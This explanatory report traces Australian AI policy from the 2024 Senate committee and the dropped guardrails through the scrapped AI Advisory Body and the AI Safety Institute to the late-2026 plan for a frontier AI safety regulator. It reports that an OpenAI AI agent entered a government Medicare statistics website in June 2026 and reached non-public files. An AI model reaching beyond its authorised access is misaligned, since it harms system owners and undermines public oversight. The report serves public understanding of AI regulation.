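### The guardrails, from the Senate report to the National AI Plan

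In November 2024 the Senate committee that had heard from Simpson-Young recommended an Australian AI Act, the broadest of the department's three legal options. It wanted the Act to define high-risk AI by principles, with a list of examples, and to cover AI that affects people's rights at work. In an interim report on elections, it had already asked the government to apply the guardrails to political uses of AI.

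In their *Dissenting report*, the committee's Coalition members, James McGrath and Linda Reynolds, said they would accept an AI Act only as a "last resort", for gaps that amendments to existing laws could not fill. They cited submissions from finance and technology industry groups, and argued that an Act would hold back private-sector productivity when growth was already close to stagnant. They also objected to treating all AI at work as high-risk. But they called the government's inaction on AI a "disgrace", and quoted its own finding that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm. That criticism is hard to reconcile with their other objections, because the guardrails were the government's main response to that finding.

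Tim Ayres replaced Husic as industry minister in May 2025. The Productivity Commission was then examining data and digital technology, and according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, it urged the government to pause work on the guardrails and make new AI laws only as a last resort. The Coalition senators had argued much the same. The commission estimated that AI could add $116 billion to the economy over a decade, and warned that the guardrails could put some of this at risk. Because that figure covers everything AI might add, it gives little idea of how much the guardrails would have cost.

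Gradient Institute disagreed with the commission. In September 2025 it responded to the commission's interim report with a submission on the limits of conventional regulation, which is the closest thing to a public comment from Gradient on the end of the guardrails. Simpson-Young has made no known statement about that decision or the cancellation of the advisory body.

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025) reported that Australia would rely on existing laws instead of new AI-specific legislation, an approach the government said would let it respond flexibly as risks emerged. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, left some room for new rules by referring to "targeted laws where needed".

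Ayres rejected the suggestion that this was a light-touch approach. He said that existing laws covered harms from AI and that regulators were responsible for enforcing them in their own sectors. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, argued that every agency should take responsibility for AI in its own field, rather than leaving it to a single AI agency.

The Australian Government (2026) formally replied to the Senate committee in March 2026. It grouped the recommendations by theme and did not say whether it accepted each one. It responded to the proposed AI Act by saying that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. It listed narrower measures instead, including a planned digital duty of care for online services, action against "nudify" apps and changes to privacy law. It did not explain what had changed since January 2024, when it had concluded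 that existing laws probably failed to prevent harm before it happened.

One of the narrower measures, a privacy change, does much less for a rejected job applicant than the guardrails would have. From 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests. In the earlier hiring example, the retailer might have to mention its applicant-scoring tool in its policy, which applicants may never read. The guardrails would have required the retailer to tell applicants directly and given the software company duties too.

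Independent senator David Pocock told ministers there were "huge, huge potential downsides to letting AI rip". He accused them of repeating industry's arguments and urged them to listen more to independent researchers and civil society. Toby Walsh, who had served on the expert group, told ABC Radio National in *Federal Government Abandons Plans to Establish a Permanent Artificial Intelligence Advisory Body* (2025) that he feared Australia would repeat the mistakes it had made with social media, "possibly on steroids", and regret missing the chance to prevent harm. The government had accepted the same argument for prevention in 2024. It could reply that it was still free to legislate when a risk appeared, but this would work only if officials noticed the risk early and Parliament acted quickly.

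### The AI Advisory Body

The government announced the permanent AI Advisory Body in the May 2024 budget. It was supposed to build on the expert group's work and give independent advice from industry, academia and civil society on AI's opportunities as well as its risks. Its remit was broader than the expert group's, which covered only the guardrails.

The budget wording quoted by Startup Daily gives a combined $21.6 million to a reshaped National AI Centre and the advisory body, and Information Age likewise describes the sum as a wider AI package. News reports often give the full amount as the body's funding. *AI Body Scrapped After 15 Months of Preparation and $188K Spent* (Evans, 2026), an Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) article, calls it "the $21.6 million AI Advisory Body". There is no published figure for the body's share, which may have been fairly small, since the centre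 had staff and programmes to pay for.

The selection process is better documented, because the government had to release internal documents under a Senate order. Information Age reported 275 applicants, and Evans gave the number as 270, which may be rounded. Officials cut the field to 12 nominees, and in February 2025 Husic contacted them to collect the paperwork for their appointments. The nominees then heard little or nothing for six months.

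On 7 August 2025 an adviser to Ayres emailed the department to ask when it would tell the candidates about "the minister's decision". The department proposed to tell the 12 nominees itself and have its recruitment contractor tell everyone else. Ayres's office approved the messages to the nominees but told the department not to contact the other 264 applicants. The email to the nominees said the decision was no reflection on them or on the process.

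Officials also received talking points for any questions. They were to cite the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI" as the reason for rethinking how the government obtained expert advice, and to mention the Productivity Commission's inquiries and the government's economic reform roundtables as other sources of advice. If pressed on why the decision had taken 15 months, they were to describe the selection process as rigorous and comprehensive.

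That answer explains only part of the delay. The department had its 12 names about nine months into the 15 between the budget and the cancellation. A federal election and a change of minister took place in the remaining six months, and these probably affected the outcome more than any difficulty in finding experts.

The department spent $188,337 on the process, including advertising, recruitment, background checks and independent advice on its fairness. The government got no advice from the people it had selected, but said that what it had learned would help with future consultations on AI policy.

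The public found out in December, about four months after the decision, when the department answered a written question from Liberal senator Jane Hume. The National AI Plan, released shortly before, did not mention the body.

None of these accounts names the 12 nominees, so it is not known whether Simpson-Young or any other member of the expert group was among them. Evans describes Walsh as a member of the scrapped body, but must mean the temporary expert group, because the government never appointed anyone to the permanent one.

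### In-house testing or outside advice

By then the government had announced a different sort of organisation, the AI Safety Institute, which Ayres (2025) said in November 2025 would be able to assess AI's risks "dynamically over time". The institute is part of the department, and its work includes testing and monitoring frontier models, advising ministers and regulators on gaps in the law, and working with similar bodies overseas. It is not a regulator and cannot give companies orders.

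An expert panel usually advises based on what its members already know and what officials show them, while an institute with its own technical staff can test a new model and retest it when it changes. A spokesperson for Ayres made roughly this case, saying the institute could test, monitor and advise on gaps in regulation without relying "solely" on outside experts. Charlton added that the institute could still draw on specialists, unions, business and its overseas counterparts.

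According to Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI safety institute*, the Business Council of Australia and the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering had called for an AI safety institute. The campaign group Australians for AI Safety welcomed the announcement.

The critics were more concerned about who would give the advice. The institute's staff work for the department, and it has no standing panel of outsiders. Alex Hawke, the opposition's industry spokesman, complained that business would lose its main forum for talking to government about AI regulation. In *Labor silences business and panders to unions on AI*, Hawke (2025) contrasted this with Ayres's view that unions should be at the "top table". The Coalition was fairly consistent on this point, having criticised the expert group in 2024 for being temporary.

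Ayres defended the arrangement at a Senate hearing in 2026. Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget* that he said he had "no apprehensions" about getting frank advice from his department, and that Britain and Canada also housed their institutes within departments. This is a reasonable defence of where the institute sits, but it does not address Pocock's worry that ministers were hearing too little from independent researchers. An official may give a minister blunt advice in private, but an outside expert can also criticise the minister in public, as Walsh did.

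The advisory body's independence would have been limited, however. Evans reports that it would also have sat within the department, and the minister was choosing its members. Like the expert group, it might have published little of its advice. The government could have had both bodies, with the institute testing models and the outside experts commenting on what the results meant for policy. Its published reasons do not explain why it could not have both.

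The institute's funding was another point of dispute. The government's March 2026 response puts it at $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, then $7.9 million a year. Dudley-Nicholson reports $29.9 million over the four years, with only $3.5 million in the first, and compares this with $120 million a year for the British institute and $50 million over five years for the Canadian one. On these figures, Australia would spend an average of about $7.5 million a year, three-quarters of Canada's rate and about a sixteenth of Britain's.

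The institute was still recruiting at the time of the hearing. A few weeks earlier, the government had appointed Kate Conroy, the air force's AI lead, as its general manager for AI governance. The institute was fully operational by July, according to *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), a page on independent MP Kate Chaney's website.

### The Guidance for AI Adoption

As the government abandoned compulsory guardrails, it continued to publish voluntary advice. In October 2025 the National AI Centre released its Guidance for AI Adoption, with resources such as editable AI policy templates. The centre simplified its material so that even very small organisations could follow it.

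The guidance seems to have largely replaced the centre's 2024 Voluntary AI Safety Standard. When the government described the centre's work in March 2026, it listed the guidance but not the standard. It was also offering one million free places on a short online course based on the guidance.

Gradient Institute announced the guidance on its website on 21 October and listed it under resources. Its staff had contributed to the 2024 standard, so it had an obvious interest in the guidance that followed, but this does not show that the institute helped write it.

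In July 2026 Kimberlee Weatherall, another former member of the expert group, told Information Age that "merely aspiration and voluntary standards aren't doing a lot" (*Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*).

### Binding rules return in 2026

Weatherall was responding to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's speech of 15 July. Albanese said the government would write a set of Australian Standards for AI into law, and a new Office of AI in his own department would lead the work. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton expected legislation in early 2027. Information Age called this a policy pivot, because the government had decided against an AI Act only the year before. But the standards had little in common with the guardrails. They were mainly about data centres' use of power and water, and about protecting artists whose work companies use to train AI.

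A week later, ministers published a list of AI safety priorities. Fraser (2026), writing for the ADM+S Centre, noted that these included the digital duty of care, further privacy reform, safety at work and the government's own use of automated decisions. Most fitted the existing approach of dealing with AI one law at a time.

The bigger change followed a security breach. On 18 June 2026 an AI agent (a system that can take actions on its own) developed by OpenAI got into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It reached public and non-public files but obtained no personal details. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Albanese said the direct consequences were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

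Parliament had set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in August, before the government knew of the breach. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported on the committee's early advice to the prime minister in October. The committee wanted independent experts stationed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to show security agencies new models early, as a condition of training them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

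Walsh wrote in a newspaper article that the committee had been too easy on Kwon. Brookes (2026), in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*, reported that when Walsh appeared on 21 October, Liberal senator Jonathon Duniam demanded to know why he had not supplied tougher questions himself. With no standing advisory body, a former member of the expert group could still reach decision-makers through routes like this.

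On 10 November Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose penalties. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026), the rules would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Companies would have to report incidents quickly, including "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists the other main duties as security controls, risk assessments, independent evaluation and published safety frameworks.

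The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that one recommendation was to consider changing criminal law. A possible new offence would apply to a company that develops a harmful model and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

| | Proposals paper, September 2024 | Announcement, November 2026 |
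| --- | --- | --- |
| What the rules would cover | High-risk uses and general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies |
| Who would have duties | Developers and deployers | Mainly developers |
| Who would assess the AI | Left open | AI Safety Institute |
| Who would enforce the rules | Existing regulators or a new one, depending on the legal option | A new AI safety regulator |

The 2026 plan revives the duties in the 2024 proposals paper to test advanced models and manage their risks, but it does not cover the hiring tool or most other everyday systems that the guardrails would have reached. It also departs from Charlton's argument against a single agency for AI. Its focus on frontier models is close to what Gradient had wanted since 2023, although the government presented it as a response to the breach and there is no sign that Gradient prompted it.

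The AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments, which would add substantially to its work, and its budget was set before the plan. The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find qualified people to test models and investigate incidents.

The joint committee published its final report later in November, with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported that the committee backed the safety regulator and wanted a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI. The joint committee also wanted companies to pay creators whose work they use in training. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* added that the committee supported training advanced models in Australia, with conditions on the companies doing it.

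In early December 2026, neither the regulator nor the new duties existed in law. The government still expected to legislate its wider AI standards in early 2027. However, EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reported on 20 November that the government had not set the size of the penalties or a timetable for the regulator, and planned more consultation before drafting the legislation.
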